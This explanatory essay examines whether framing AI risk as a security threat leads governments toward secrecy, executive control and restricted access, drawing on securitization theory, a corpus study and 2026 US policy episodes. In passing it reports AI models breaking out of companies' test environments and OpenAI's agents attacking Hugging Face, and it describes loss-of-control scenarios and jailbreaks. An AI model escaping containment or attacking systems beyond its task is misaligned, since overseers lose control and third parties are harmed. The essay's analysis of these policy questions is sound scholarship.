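# Security framing of AI risk and whether it leads governments to restrict AI

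## What does it mean to treat AI risk as a security matter?

Security framing of AI risk means presenting artificial intelligence as a danger to the survival of a state or of humanity. Framing an issue means presenting it so that some of its features, and therefore some responses, stand out over others. Officials who think of a language model as a consumer product will probably turn to labels and liability law, while officials who think of it as a weapon will want to know who can get access to it. Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe and of hostile powers therefore push governments toward secrecy, executive control and restricted access. Others answer that the danger itself, rivalry between states or the commercial interests of AI companies drive policy. Some of them add that security talk loosens rules on AI as often as it tightens them.

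People on all sides of this argument tend to conflate two frames. In the national-security frame, AI is a danger to a state, usually because an adversary might steal it, use it or build a better version first. In the catastrophic-risk frame, AI is a danger to humanity as a whole, because someone might use it to kill very large numbers of people or because humans might lose control of it. The two frames can support opposite policies, since people who mainly fear losing to China have a reason to build AI faster, and those who mainly fear losing control of it have a reason to slow down.

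### Securitization theory

The academic version of the critics' argument starts from securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Other scholars call them the Copenhagen School, after the institute where they worked. Securitization happens when people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to the theory, traces the idea back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform actions as well as describe things. Saying "I do" at a wedding, for example, changes a person's legal situation. Buzan and his colleagues thought that calling something a threat to survival could work in a similar way.

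In an imaginary case, a defense minister tells parliament that a rival state will soon have an AI system able to shut down the power grid, and asks for the power to seize data centers. In the theory's terms, the minister is the *securitizing actor*, usually a person or group with enough authority for the claim to be taken seriously. The state and its power supply are the *referent object*, the thing to be protected. The rival's system is the claimed threat to survival, the seizure power is the exceptional measure, and parliament is the *audience*. So far the minister has only made a securitizing move. Securitization happens when parliament accepts both that the threat exists and that it warrants the measure.

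On this account, an issue can fall into one of three categories. It can be outside politics, with neither officials nor the public taking much interest. It can be political, with governments handling it through the usual rules, budgets and public arguments. Or it can be a security issue, which exempts it from those rules. Issues move between these categories over time, but not in proportion to the harm they do. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year than terrorist attacks do. Governments have accepted traffic deaths as a fact of life, but have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

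Wæver warned in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) that when officials call something a security problem, they claim a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it, and they also decide what counts as necessary. "Power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization," he wrote, to gain control over an issue. He also noted that after 1989, with the Cold War threat gone, security establishments took up the environment, migration and drugs partly to stay relevant. He preferred "less security, more politics," which meant moving problems back to where people can bargain over them. Some critics of the Copenhagen School disagree. They think climate change is dire enough to deserve the security label, because the label brings money and attention that ordinary politics hasn't. People who fear an AI catastrophe can make the same argument.

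The theory is probably weakest in its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a long review of the research, found that the Copenhagen School did not specify who the audience is or how an observer would know it had agreed. There may also be several audiences. The security scholar Paul Roe argued that Tony Blair failed to win the British public's support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq but did get Parliament's formal consent, which was enough. AI policy has the same ambiguity, since a measure may depend on the acceptance of voters, a legislature, or only a few senior officials. Evidence that one of these groups finds AI frightening doesn't show what the others will do.

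A later group of scholars, sometimes labeled the Paris School, focused less on speeches. Didier Bigo argued that migration became a security matter in Europe through population profiling, risk assessment and the working habits of police officers, border guards and intelligence staff, as well as through what politicians said. Tugba Basaran showed that governments had used ordinary laws to create holding zones inside airports, even though these zones look exceptional. Thierry Balzacq similarly argued that using the European Union's shared databases turned some of the people who worked with them into security professionals. The Copenhagen authors had allowed for something like this in a passage on "institutionalized securitizations" in the 1998 book, which Buzan and Wæver (2009) point back to in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*.

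If the Paris School is right, an observer who waits for a declared emergency will miss much of what happens, because a restriction on AI can arrive through a licensing form or a procurement rule that nobody debates as a matter of survival. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, similarly argues that the older theory explains well enough why AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how governments then put the security framing into practice.

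### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Securitization in the 1998 sense is all or nothing, but a lot of AI policy falls in between. Climate researchers faced this problem earlier. The political scientist Olaf Corry argued in 2012 that talk of threats and talk of risks have different structures. A threat causes harm directly, so the response is to stop it, whereas a risk is a set of conditions under which harm might happen, so the response is to change those conditions. Mark Rhinard and colleagues built on such work in a 2024 study of climate adaptation, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted their scheme to AI.

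| Framing | What the speaker describes | What the speaker proposes | What this justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-based | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Defense against an outside danger | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action |
| Risk-based | Conditions that could lead to harm | Better governance and more resilience | Precaution, including safety margins |
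| Ordinary politics | An issue that people can measure and adjust | The most benefit overall | Trade-offs against other goods |

An official could approach the same AI model, one that gives useful help with designing a pathogen, in three ways. In a threat-based account, the official names the terrorist group or foreign laboratory that wants the model and asks for powers to keep it from them. In a risk-based account, the official points to weak screening at companies that sell synthetic DNA and to models that nobody tested before release, and asks for screening and tests. In ordinary politics, the official weighs the model's help to vaccine researchers against the chance of misuse and settles on a rule that both the researchers and people concerned about safety can accept.

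Risk-based framing is mostly the mild option, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that it can spread a vague and permanent sense of insecurity, because managing a risk, unlike defeating an enemy, never ends. Together with the Paris School's point about routine, this means that risk-based framing could also lead to a good deal of restriction, though more slowly and through more administrative procedure.

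Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 texts to see which of these logics appears in American debate. The texts came from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). The researchers labeled passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation," "adversary" and "militarization," starting with codes from the theory and adding more after a first reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

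The clearest contrast in the corpus is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI and the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings in the order and 3.34% in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.60% in the order and 10.67% in the report. The commission also referred to China 696 times. The share for "militarization" was higher still, at 43.7%, in a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which provides analysis to members of Congress. Two texts in the corpus had no security framing, one of them a 2024 State Department text on AI and sustainable development.

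Across the whole corpus, military language goes with naming an opponent much more than with using the vocabulary of threat, though the numbers are small and the paper doesn't dwell on the pattern. The code "adversary" appears together with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once. The corresponding counts are 11 and 7 for "threat," and 27 and 66 for "risk." Some of these codes are much more common than others, so dividing by their totals (255 for "adversary," 383 for "threat," 1,135 for "risk") gives a rough correction. The rate of overlap with "militarization" is then 7.1% for "adversary," 2.9% for "threat," and 2.4% for "risk."

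The study provides limited evidence about the effects of framing. The authors selected only 25 texts, based on authority and relevance, and don't list them all. They also report no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. Both authors work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which funded the research. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it is relevant to their conclusion in favor of managing risks over naming threats.

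The gap between the two documents in the headline comparison may also reflect their assignments more than any choice of frame. An executive order is a piece of regulation, so it contains a lot of regulatory language, and Congress set up the national security commission to write about national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly suggest that an institution's mandate shapes its discourse. They also suggest that the president's politics may matter, because most of the threat-based texts date from the first Trump administration and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call this inconclusive. The two strongest threat-based government texts are both from the Trump years and both about national security, so the effect of politics can't be separated from that of subject. Most importantly, the study measured the language of the texts, not whether more restriction followed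 the threat-based ones than the risk-based ones.

### Humanity or the state

Whom a speaker wants to protect is a separate question from whether the speaker talks of threats or risks. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and goes on to put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement presents the human species as in danger and names no adversary. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read it as a call to protect the "free world," represented by the United States, from rivals such as China. The Center and Aschenbrenner both expect AI to become extremely powerful, but they disagree about who would be harmed.

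Buzan and Wæver use the term *macrosecuritization* for securitization on a scale above the single state, including cases where the thing to be protected is humanity. They had long argued that most security politics happens at the level of states and similar groups, partly because such groups easily cast each other as threats. The other reason they gave is that a speaker who wants to protect the whole species has trouble finding an audience with the power to act, since no government answers to humanity as a whole. Nathan Sears, a political scientist, later blamed rivalry between great powers for the failure of earlier attempts at macrosecuritization.

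The two distinctions give four combinations, and the corpus has an example of each. The 2019 commission and Aschenbrenner describe threats to a nation or bloc. Biden's order mostly covers risks within one country. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, issued joint statements in 2023 and 2024 that describe risks to humanity and call for international governance. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put the Center for AI Safety's statement in the fourth category, threats to humanity, because it refers to extinction and nuclear war and conveys urgency.

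That last classification is open to doubt, because the statement could reasonably be coded as risk-based. It uses the word "mitigating" and names no enemy, though naming one is among the paper's criteria for threat-based language. It also asks for no particular measure. It mentions both pandemics, which bring to mind hospitals and vaccines, and nuclear war, which brings to mind deterrence and state secrets, so readers can take it either way. This makes it harder to blame or credit the extinction warnings for a later policy, since the most famous of them is compatible with almost any policy.

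Wæver raised an older objection to treating dangers without an enemy as security matters. He thought that security in the traditional sense was a contest of wills, in which one side tries to impose itself on another, and that environmental damage fitted badly because nobody intends it. AI accidents fit badly for the same reason. Loss of control differs because it can be described as involving a hostile will. Bareis and Ackerl, who criticize the catastrophic narrative, describe its proponents as treating AI as a potentially autonomous agent that might seek power and seize critical infrastructure. But the will in that scenario belongs to a machine, which a foreign ministry has no obvious way to sanction or deter.

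The two frames sometimes lead to the same rule. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that requires AI companies to guard their model weights, the trained parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. The motive might be to keep the weights from China, but the rule also keeps them from terrorists, which benefits everyone. Required safeguards on what models can do in biology would work the same way. But the frames can also conflict. A state that sees AI chiefly as a prize will spend heavily to win it and take less care, and at the extreme it might attack a rival's data centers to avoid coming second. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect of securitization depends less on whom a government says it is protecting than on how it describes the threat and what it then does.

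A security frame centered on humanity could also be used to justify harsh measures. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a security policy aimed at ensuring humankind's survival. Hobson and Corry (2023) replied under the same main title, asking in their subtitle whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. The worry makes sense on Wæver's logic, because if naming a threat to the state lets officials claim any means necessary to save it, naming a threat to everyone could support an even larger claim.

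### What counts as a restrictive response

Arguments about whether framing "leads to control" go nowhere unless the parties agree on what control would look like. A restrictive response is a government measure that does at least one of the following:

- It withholds information. Officials classify test results, for instance, or forbid a company to publish its research.
- It limits who may build or use a system. A licensing rule would do this. So would an export control, which is a legal power to forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals.
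- It moves decisions to the executive or to the security agencies, and so away from legislatures, courts and civilian regulators.

An observer can check each of these against documents that show what the government published and who needed permission before and after, and who had to sign the decision. Security agencies have unusual means of bringing them all about. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, points out that these agencies can classify information and decide who takes part in strategic programs, and that classification also gives them some control over what the public is told. This makes it harder for the audience to judge whether a threat is real, because they may not get to see the evidence.

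These outcomes don't always occur together. Biden's 2023 order required developers of AI models above a certain threshold to report on their training processes and test results. This gave the government more information and shifted some power toward the executive, since a president imposed it by order, but it did not itself stop anyone from using a model. Whether the public got less information would depend on what officials did with the reports. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider a reporting duty of this kind close to ordinary politics, comparable to the duties drug makers and aircraft builders already have. They think that a system in which the government registers, monitors and controls every AI model above some level of capability would be different, and would probably need securitization first.

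A policy can also be restrictive without slowing AI down. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. If Congress set up something like the original, AI would advance faster, but the work would be secret and controlled by the executive, which would make the program restrictive on two of the three measures. Calling a policy restrictive doesn't imply that it is good or bad. Keeping a working recipe for a pathogen off the internet is restrictive, and few people would object to it.

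### The causal problem

Suppose a government calls a new AI model a danger to national security in March and bans its sale abroad in June. The security framing may have led to the ban, as critics would predict. Or perhaps the model really could break into banks, and any competent government would have both sounded the alarm and stopped the sale. In that case the danger caused both the framing and the ban, and the framing had no effect of its own. Or perhaps officials had already decided on the ban in January for trade reasons, and used security language in March because it was the easiest way to get the ban through. The speech comes before the ban in all three cases, so the order of events can't show which explanation is right.

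Securitization theory in its original form is not much help in choosing between them. The Copenhagen School deliberately set aside whether a threat is real and studied how people come to agree that it is. That was sensible for their purposes, since it let them explain why governments treat some lesser harms as emergencies. But an observer who wants to see what security language adds would need to hold the reality of the danger constant.

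The evidence in the field also has problems. *‘Securitization’ revisited* discusses a scholar who proposed treating a change in policy as the sign that an audience had accepted that something was a threat. Researchers who do this can't then use securitization to explain the change, because they have defined one by the other. Researchers have also mostly studied successful securitization, so the record has too few cases in which someone warned of a danger and the warning had no effect. The order of events is often unclear as well. Huysmans observed that databases, computer networks and other technical tools frequently exist before the political framing and shape it. Officials who already have export-control powers and the staff to use them may come to see a new technology as an export-control problem.

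Scholars can read the same facts in opposite ways. Most scholars of asylum and migration in the European Union hold that governments there turned both into security issues. Christina Boswell studied migration control after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and found very few attempts in public speech to link migrants to terrorism. Where policy did link them, it mostly used migration controls against terrorists rather than using counterterrorism to control migration. The disagreement is about whether to count speeches or practices, and a similar one is likely over AI.

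Guzzini (2011), in *Securitization as a causal mechanism*, suggested a more modest causal claim, which treats securitization as a mechanism, something less than a general law and more than a description. A researcher can then show, step by step, how alarm led to restriction in a particular case without claiming that it usually does. That aim seems about right, though this approach can't measure the size of the effect. Much of the writing on AI doesn't meet this standard of proof. Bareis and Ackerl, for example, say that the narrative of catastrophic AI is already turning into policy decisions, and they cite remarks made in September 2023 by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Her remarks show that she had heard the warning, but they don't establish that the Commission made a rule it would not otherwise have made.

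Some kinds of evidence could better show whether security language leads to restrictions. Experimenters can describe the same danger to different people in different words, though survey respondents don't usually make policy. Dated drafts and internal memos can show whether a measure existed before the language officials used to defend it. Comparing governments helps if they face roughly the same AI models but talk about them differently. Failed securitizing moves would be especially useful because they show what officials do when an audience rejects the claim that something is a security threat, but researchers have collected few of them.

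## By what steps would security framing lead to secrecy and control?

Critics of security framing describe how a warning about AI could lead to lasting government control over it. First, officials or experts call AI a threat, which makes exceptional powers acceptable. Responsibility then moves to agencies that usually work by classifying information and denying access. Officials there expect to be blamed for a disaster but not for missed benefits, so they reject assurances that harm is unlikely. People outside these agencies can't easily challenge them because much of the evidence is now classified. If the government goes too far, it later gives up only part of the power it took.

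Anton Leicht's August 2026 essay on American policy, *Locked Down*, is the fullest recent version of this argument. He describes hurried decisions by officials and companies rather than a plot. The government often partly reverses these decisions, but they still leave information more controlled and power more concentrated. Leicht also thinks the dangers are real and that states will respond to them whatever anyone says. His essay is therefore awkward evidence that framing is the main cause, since he would expect much the same sequence if officials reacted to incidents without any security rhetoric.

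### Making exceptional powers acceptable

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, argue that public fear of AI produces bad rules. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that AI systems can pose real threats, but argue that talk of extinction crowds out deliberation, so that people stop asking what harm a restriction would do and policymakers then adopt rules that discourage useful innovation.

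One example is a 2023 essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted governments to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, track every advanced chip sold, and be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Such an airstrike can look reasonable to someone who accepts that the alternative is human extinction, though few people would consider one to prevent job losses or biased hiring software. But Yudkowsky holds no office, so his essay shows what framing AI as a catastrophic risk could justify, but isn't evidence that officials have accepted that framing.

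Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, calls artificial general intelligence an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in the subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarized an earlier version. Mueller thinks that the notion of a machine with general, humanlike intelligence is flawed, and that people who fear it are attributing human traits to software. In his view, the resulting climate of fear invites authoritarian intervention through overregulation and centralized control of the digital economy. People who fear a machine that could do anything will probably want control over computing in general, because rules for a single use, such as medical programs, wouldn't address their fear.

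Mueller's argument is weaker against dangers that don't depend on general intelligence. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is also skeptical of catastrophe talk, but it points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. It expects the necessary interventions to be less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe suggest. This position seems better than Mueller's because it doesn't require AI to be harmless.

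Politicians may also want more power for their own reasons. In *The 'Stomp Reflex'*, Luke Kemp (2021), who works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, described a tendency among politicians to reach for more power in a crisis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, 32 countries used their militaries or military ordinances to enforce the rules. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) called the study of catastrophes vital, but wanted researchers to account for the dangers of the exceptional actions governments might take to prevent a catastrophe.

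The stomp reflex has some statistical support. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, studied how governments use emergency powers after natural disasters. They thought the most plausible explanation for one unexpected result was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that basic human rights suffer more where it is easier to declare a state of emergency, which suggests that the law matters as well as the impulse. The reflex is probably weaker when nobody can see the crisis yet, as with most warnings about AI, than after a flood or pandemic has already happened.

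Audiences can also reject the security label. California's bill SB 1047 would have required safety testing of AI models and made large technology companies liable for harms. The Center for AI Safety helped draft it, and Bareis and colleagues cite the bill's language about catastrophic harms as evidence that the extinction narrative is shaping policy. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. After AI models broke out of several companies' test environments in 2026, Thallam blamed faulty test setups that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented (*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, 2026). He suggested a fairly ordinary remedy, which was for Congress to require companies to report such incidents.

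However, officials don't always need to persuade a new audience. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used existing export-control law against the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's conclusion that the government has enormous power to treat AI as a national-security asset but no coherent standard for when to use it. When such a law is already available, only a few senior officials need to be persuaded. Public skepticism therefore probably does more to stop new laws than to limit the use of existing ones.

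### Moving the issue to the security agencies

The next step in the argument depends on which agencies are responsible for AI risk. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave a central role to two security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, these agencies decide in classified settings what level of hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model." Developers may then voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

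Leicht thinks the opportunity created by early access matters more than the formal terms. Once NSA staff see a model first, they will realize they could act on what they find. An official who dislikes a feature can delay the release without banning the model, by running tests slowly or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, similarly asked whether the voluntary framework could become coercive in practice.

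The label can also change what officials think they are deciding. Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) warned in October, in *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices. Mailyn Fidler had described how this happens in a longer law review article, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprinted in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*. Fidler argues that policymakers make a problem urgent by recasting it as one of cybersecurity. Security then seems to override every other consideration, and policymakers defer to specialists, which makes it hard for anyone else to see why the government chose what it did. Fidler's cases include misinformation, antitrust and laws on children's use of social media.

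This could happen with AI when officials decide whether hospitals may run a powerful open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter. The decision involves cost, patient privacy, the quality of care and dependence on a few suppliers. If officials treat it as a cybersecurity question, they will mostly ask whether attackers could misuse the model, and they will ask a cybersecurity specialist. Fidler's argument is harder to apply to frontier AI than to social media, because some frontier models can break into computers. It still applies when officials conclude that, because a model can find flaws in software, security agencies should decide who may use it for any purpose.

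Washington's agencies and legislators compete over this role, though, and the security agencies don't always win. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office (2026), the bill would let the secretary of homeland security, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, order a company to slow or shut down an AI system capable of catastrophic harm. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* recounts that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. Their bill would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors to keep AI governance from being "buried inside the national security apparatus," a phrase Fidler and Kristoffersen quote.

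The executive branch is divided as well. Trump put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. Leicht says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. He also notes the return of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which many had expected to disappear. These cases count against the claim that AI inevitably ends up with the intelligence agencies, but the Bessent example also shows that civilian officials can push for security controls.

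Security agencies may also prefer to spread AI widely. In the same June order, Trump sought to get defensive AI to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Later that month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organizations to prepare for faster attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reads this as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can confine these abilities to well-meaning users. If so, they have more reason to help defenders than to keep models to themselves. Talk of an AI arms race might also lead armed forces to adopt AI quickly. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that such talk weakens the safety standards that engineers would normally apply to military systems. But an army that adopts AI quickly can still want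 to deny it to everyone else, so the objection that security framing need not lead to secrecy is strongest for agencies whose main job is defense.

### Refusing probabilistic assurances

Leicht's most specific prediction is that security officials will ask a series of questions, starting with open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, other people can train the safeguards out, so officials have an easy case for restriction. Officials will then turn to models that customers reach only through the developer's own servers. They will ask whether a rival could collect a model's answers and use them to train a copy (distillation), whether a paying customer could find a prompt that gets around the safeguards (a jailbreak), and whether a spy could steal the model from a poorly guarded data center.

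Companies can answer these questions only in terms of probability and time. They might reply that copying the model would take a while and that there probably won't be many jailbreaks. If a company's filter stops 99.9% of dangerous requests and attackers send 100,000, about 100 will get through. An engineer may consider that a good filter, but an intelligence official will probably want to know about those 100 requests.

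Leicht attributes the refusal to intelligence officials' low tolerance for risk and to politicians' anxiety. Both could arise because officials get more blame for harm than credit for benefits. For example, releasing a model might bring $10 billion in benefits and carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, a tenth of the benefits, so society would gain from the release. But an official who would take all the blame for a disaster and get credit for only a twentieth of the benefits would weigh $0.5 billion against $1 billion and refuse. Critics of drug regulators have long made a similar point, since patients harmed by a bad drug are easy to identify, while most patients harmed by a delay are not.

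Blame isn't always so lopsided. According to Leicht, the Trump administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 after long negotiations, relying on a classifier, a program that screens out dangerous requests but can't be perfect. Leicht also thinks the government needs the leading AI companies to stay in business, both to protect the stock market and to keep its strategic edge. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, warned in June that China was months or even weeks from matching American frontier AI. If voters would punish a president for losing to China, delay is politically risky too. The asymmetry in blame therefore seems more plausible for an agency whose only task is to prevent attacks than for a president who also has to answer for the economy.

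### Secrecy and the claim to expertise

Classification could make the earlier steps hard to undo. Leicht says the government already plans to classify its decisions about which models are covered, and he expects the secrecy to reinforce itself. He predicts that intelligence agencies will argue that only they have the relevant knowledge, security standards and capacity, and that outsiders without a clearance won't be able to check that claim. Each secret decision would then give the agencies more experience that outsiders don't get. Leicht reports that in August the administration refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models.

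People who worry about AI catastrophe could lose influence this way too, and some of them would have contributed to it by raising the alarm. Leicht expects that if the trend continues, outside experts will arrive at the White House to discuss the risks of some future model and find that everyone who matters is in the Situation Room.

But the intelligence agencies don't build the models, and they aren't currently the main source of knowledge about them. Companies test their own systems before release. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined what had gone wrong. Leicht himself thinks organizations like these have the greatest concentration of expertise outside the AI developers.

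Security agencies can also be wrong about their own specialty. A commentary in CyberScoop gives the earlier example of the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way in. Officials repeatedly vouched for its security, but in 1994 researchers found a serious flaw that let unauthorized parties exploit the government's way in. Outsiders could do similar checks on AI only if they had access to the models and permission to publish, and according to this step of the argument, they would lose both.

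### What remains after a retreat

Leicht compares the way control accumulates to a ratchet. An agency begins with a sweeping restriction, critics force it to accept a milder one, and the milder one remains in force. David Sacks, for example, fought the original version of the June executive order. The order survived, and by Leicht's account Sacks won only a marginal delay and a shorter review period for new models.

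The government can gain the remaining control without a new law. The June export-control directive took Fable 5 off the market, and although the government later allowed its release, Leicht thinks no sane developer will now release a frontier model without asking first. He expects companies that host models, and multinationals that want to move model parameters abroad, to end up asking for permission too. For the later stages, he mostly points to existing powers, including the export regulations and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defense.

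*Cybersecurity and Executive Power* describes an earlier retreat of this kind. When members of Congress proposed emergency powers over the internet, civil libertarians attacked the idea as an "internet kill switch," and later drafts had softer language. Even under those drafts, it appeared that the president could keep the power to disconnect compromised parts of the network without a judge's prior approval. This only partly supports Leicht, because the drafts were proposed legislation and had no legal force.

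Companies could stop the ratchet by refusing to cooperate or by going to court, though courts can do little unless someone sues. So far, Leicht writes, companies have complied, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. Anthropic is an unlikely opponent of government control because it takes security seriously, and many libertarians who would normally defend a company in its position dislike it. But this describes only a few companies in one year. Leicht names Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as well-resourced defenders of open-weight models, and either would have more reason to fight.

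How long the controls last also depends on the technology. Leicht concedes that governments failed to lock down encryption, which he thinks was too elusive to control. He considers AI easier to control because it depends on expensive chips and large data centers, and because a government could use advanced AI to monitor everyone else's. Uren, by contrast, says freely available open-weight models have closed the gap with the frontier. If he is right, American companies could go on asking for permission long after the rules stopped keeping dangerous abilities from anyone. It is also too early to call any of the 2026 measures a ratchet, since Leicht was writing only a few months after they began.

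### What to look for

Each step predicts something that an observer could check.

| Step | What one would see if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The label makes exceptional powers acceptable | Legislators or senior officials support a power on security grounds after rejecting it on other grounds | They hear the security case and still refuse |
| The issue moves to agencies that classify and deny | Security agencies gain the final say, and civilian agencies lose it | Commerce or the Treasury keeps control, or security agencies spread the technology |
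| Officials refuse probabilistic assurances | Approvals become slower or rarer even as safeguards improve | Officials set an acceptable failure rate and approve models that meet it |
| Secrecy leaves only insiders able to claim expertise | Test results disappear from public view, and officials stop consulting outside evaluators | Outside evaluators keep their access and change some decisions |
| Partial reversals leave a residue | A rule or habit of asking permission lasts for years, even after the original worry fades | The rule expires, a court strikes it down, or companies release models without asking |

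Greater danger alone could explain most of the middle column, so comparing two equally capable models that officials describe differently would be more informative. Open-weight models may allow this comparison. Leicht points out that the leading ones are Chinese, so officials can call them dangerous, bad for American business and the product of theft. If Washington restricted a Chinese model but not an equally capable American one, the danger of the technology couldn't explain the difference, but either the security framing or rivalry with China might.

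## Does the framing change what citizens and legislators support?

People who read about the dangers of AI become more worried about it and, in some experiments, a little more supportive of regulation. But no published experiment seems to have tested whether security framing makes people more willing to accept secret test results or limits on who may use a model. So the evidence mostly covers the first step of the process critics describe, in which an audience hears a warning and decides whether to believe it.

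Experiments can separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the danger itself, because researchers randomly assign people to read different texts. AI is equally dangerous for everyone in the sample, so any difference between the groups' answers must be due to the text or chance.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 respondents. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some respondents read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, others read five about immediate risks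 or five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

Respondents then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. When the June respondents used a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the 69 hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi had registered in advance. The correction was needed because, with that many hypotheses, a few will look true by chance.

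The evidence on distraction is more mixed than the title suggests. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the result nearly supported the critics. In June the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been due to chance. The June experiment probably deserves more weight, since it had more respondents and each of them rated every statement, while those in May rated only one of each type. In February the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points on the five-point scale.

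Respondents also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes from these experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true." That conclusion is too strong, because a survey respondent can rate both kinds of harm highly, while legislatures have limited time for hearings and regulators have limited staff.

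The distraction claim is often about officials. Writing for AlgorithmWatch, an organization that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives talk about future catastrophe to make present harms look small and to make themselves seem like the only people able to manage the technology. He says American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 listed proven risks and never mentioned societal collapse. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning and, a few seconds later, praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

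If Kayser-Bril is right, catastrophe talk leads to weaker rules, whereas critics of securitization expect harsher ones. But he describes a sequence of events without testing what caused it, and ordinary lobbying could have produced the same sequence even if catastrophe talk distracted no one. ChatGPT also came out during that period, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis of the distraction argument, suggests that ChatGPT caused both the rush of investment in AI and the growing worry about extinction.

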